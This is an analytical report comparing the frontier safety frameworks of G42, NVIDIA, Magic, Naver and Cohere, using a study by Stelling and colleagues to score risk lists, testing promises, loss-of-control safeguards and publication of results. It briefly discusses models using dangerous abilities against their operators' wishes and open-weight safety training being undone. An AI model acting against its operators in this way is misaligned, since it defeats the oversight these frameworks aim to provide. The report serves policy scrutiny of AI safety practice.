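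Based on the published weights, G42's score for risk identification would fall from 17% to about 13%, just below NVIDIA's, if it got no credit for outside validation. Its overall score would fall by only one point. The conflict of interest therefore matters when judging how well G42 chose its risks, but it hardly affects G42's third place, which comes mainly from governance and security. METR is no more independent a judge, since it also advised G42, so a review by someone who had no part in the framework would be useful.

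### Looking for risks that are not on the list

SaferAI also checked whether companies look for dangers they haven't thought of, for instance by asking testers to explore a new model without a list of harms. Amazon scored highest of the twelve companies, at 10%. G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% for brief references to red-teaming and to testing for emerging risks, and Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 0%.

Every company's choice of risks seems limited, even where the company had good reasons for it, because a list drawn up in 2024 or 2025 reflects what people feared then. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but OpenAI later removed it, according to Stelling and colleagues. NVIDIA's hazard repository will mostly record new kinds of harm only after somebody has suffered them.

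### Safeguards against loss of control

A company can name a risk without having any protection against it. Stelling and colleagues looked for what they call assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model with dangerous abilities will not use them against its operators' wishes. Companies earned credit for a credible plan to develop these methods, evidence that the methods would be enough, and a statement of the assumptions behind them. The median score was 6%, the lowest of any kind of safeguard in the study.

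NVIDIA scored 7%, Magic 5%, G42 2%, and Naver and Cohere 0%. Naver had put loss of control first among its risks in 2024, but it had no more protection against that risk than Cohere, which had declined to cover the subject. This makes Naver's July 2026 revision less regrettable, because it removed a risk category and a schedule of checks but no safeguards.

The larger developers were not far ahead. OpenAI scored highest, with 30%, for describing how a safe model should behave, though it set no measurable target. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its models were safe but didn't explain how. Much of the science this requires doesn't exist yet, and nobody could expect a company as small as Magic to invent it. A small company could still state the level of model ability at which it would need such methods, and say it won't go past that level until somebody has developed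 them.

### What the companies promise to test

Stelling and colleagues also scored the companies' promises about testing. The elicitation score depends on whether a company would push a model as hard as an attacker would.

| Company | Testing for dangerous abilities, overall | Elicitation | Fixed frequency | Outsiders repeat the tests | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 31% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
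| Naver (2024 framework) | 23% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 16% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Of the five companies, only G42 got any credit for elicitation. Elicitation matters a lot when a company wants to leave out a risk, because a model's poor score is weak evidence that it is harmless if testers made little effort to draw out its abilities.

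Naver scored 90% for frequency, the second highest of the twelve after Anthropic's 100%, and its entire 23% for testing comes from that score. It earned the 90% by promising quarterly checks, although it never said what they would test for. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They check whether a company describes a process, but can't tell whether the process is any good. Version 2.0 drops the schedule, so Naver would probably lose almost all of these points.

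NVIDIA benefits from the same limitation. It scored 50% for ranking risks by severity and probability because of what the study calls a "sophisticated quantitative scoring framework", although the framework's formula can't produce the result in its own worked example. NVIDIA did badly on testing despite naming more benchmarks than most, because it doesn't say how hard its engineers should push a model in tests or how often they should run them.

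Cohere scored 0% for testing, although its framework describes evaluations throughout development. The framework gives no schedule for them and doesn't mention fine-tuning or other ways to bring out hidden abilities. Cohere has a clear method for ranking ordinary harms by likelihood and severity, for which it scored 75%, the highest of all twelve companies, but it has no method for finding out whether its models could do anything worse.

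All the scores here are for what companies promised, whether or not they did it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Among the smaller signatories, G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits but does not appear to have published the findings of any.

The study raises a similar doubt about smaller companies in general. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these practices, or that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's record so far fits the second possibility better, though a company could equally be doing the work without reporting it.

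### From a named risk to a published result

The public can judge a company's choice of risks only if it sees test results, and the five companies have made very different arrangements for that:

| Company | Risks named | Tests named in the framework | Who is to see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Biology, cyber | LAB-Bench, WMDP-Bio, Cybench, eyeballvul, then in-depth tests | Its governance board and executive committee, at least every six months |
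| NVIDIA | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination | WMDP, an adapted MBPP, TruthfulQA, BBQ and others | Readers of its model cards |
| Magic | Cyber, AI R&D, replication, biology | LiveCodeBench as a trigger, with tests for the four risks to follow | Its board, every quarter |
| Naver (2024 framework) | Loss of control, misuse | None | No promise to publish |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual abuse material, discrimination, insecure code | Standard benchmarks and its own evaluations, without names | Partly outsiders, through public benchmarks and red-teaming exercises |

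G42's framework calls for detailed results on its most advanced models at least twice a year, so G42 should have produced about three rounds by August 2026. These results go to senior staff, which is why the company's public transparency report gave no biology or cyber scores. The X-Risks Leaderboard was meant to be the public part of this work. If G42's models are as far below its thresholds as it presumably believes, publishing the scores would do it little harm and would be the best available defence of its short list of risks.

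NVIDIA's arrangement is more open, and its documents on Nemotron 3 Ultra are an example of what the public can learn from it. In the model card, NVIDIA (2026) describes a general-purpose model for building agents and chatbots, suited to "high-stakes analytical workloads". In its technical report, NVIDIA says the model is about as accurate as other open models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. According to the report, the model's reinforcement learning covered safety as well as reasoning, code and agent tasks.

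Safety training changes how a model responds to a request for help with a weapon, while a test for dangerous abilities measures how much help the model could give if somebody undid that training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to undo it, so the test matters more for an open-weight model.

The same limit applies to the misuse test that NVIDIA ran on the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The fall in the model's risk score shows that it became less willing to help, but not whether its help would have been useful to an attacker. A model that gives useless advice on pathogens can safely refuse less often than one that gives good advice, so a refusal score is hard to interpret without also measuring the model's ability.

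NVIDIA could use the comparison with rival models as a justification. If Ultra is no better than models people can already download, its release adds little to the danger, which is the first of the Frontier Model Forum's tests. But NVIDIA would have to show that Ultra is no better at the dangerous tasks, since models with equal accuracy on general benchmarks can differ greatly in biology. Somebody would also need to have tested the rivals. Even then, small increases in risk from each developer could add up to what the Forum calls risk creep.

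NVIDIA's ordinary benchmarks for Ultra include KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast code for graphics chips. Faster code makes it cheaper to train AI models, so this skill is a small part of automated AI R&D, a risk missing from NVIDIA's four hazards. NVIDIA can evidently measure some of the relevant skills, and does so because its customers want them. Setting a score that would count as a warning would take little more work.

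Naver's 10,000 checks could not give that kind of warning about the two risks it dropped, because they cover everyday harms in its services.

Outsiders could settle some of these questions themselves. Any laboratory with enough computing power can test the open-weight models that NVIDIA and Cohere publish, even for risks the companies' frameworks leave out. Outside testers need permission to test a model that stays on a company's own servers, and they may also need protection from the company if the results are bad. Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and all twelve companies scored 0%.
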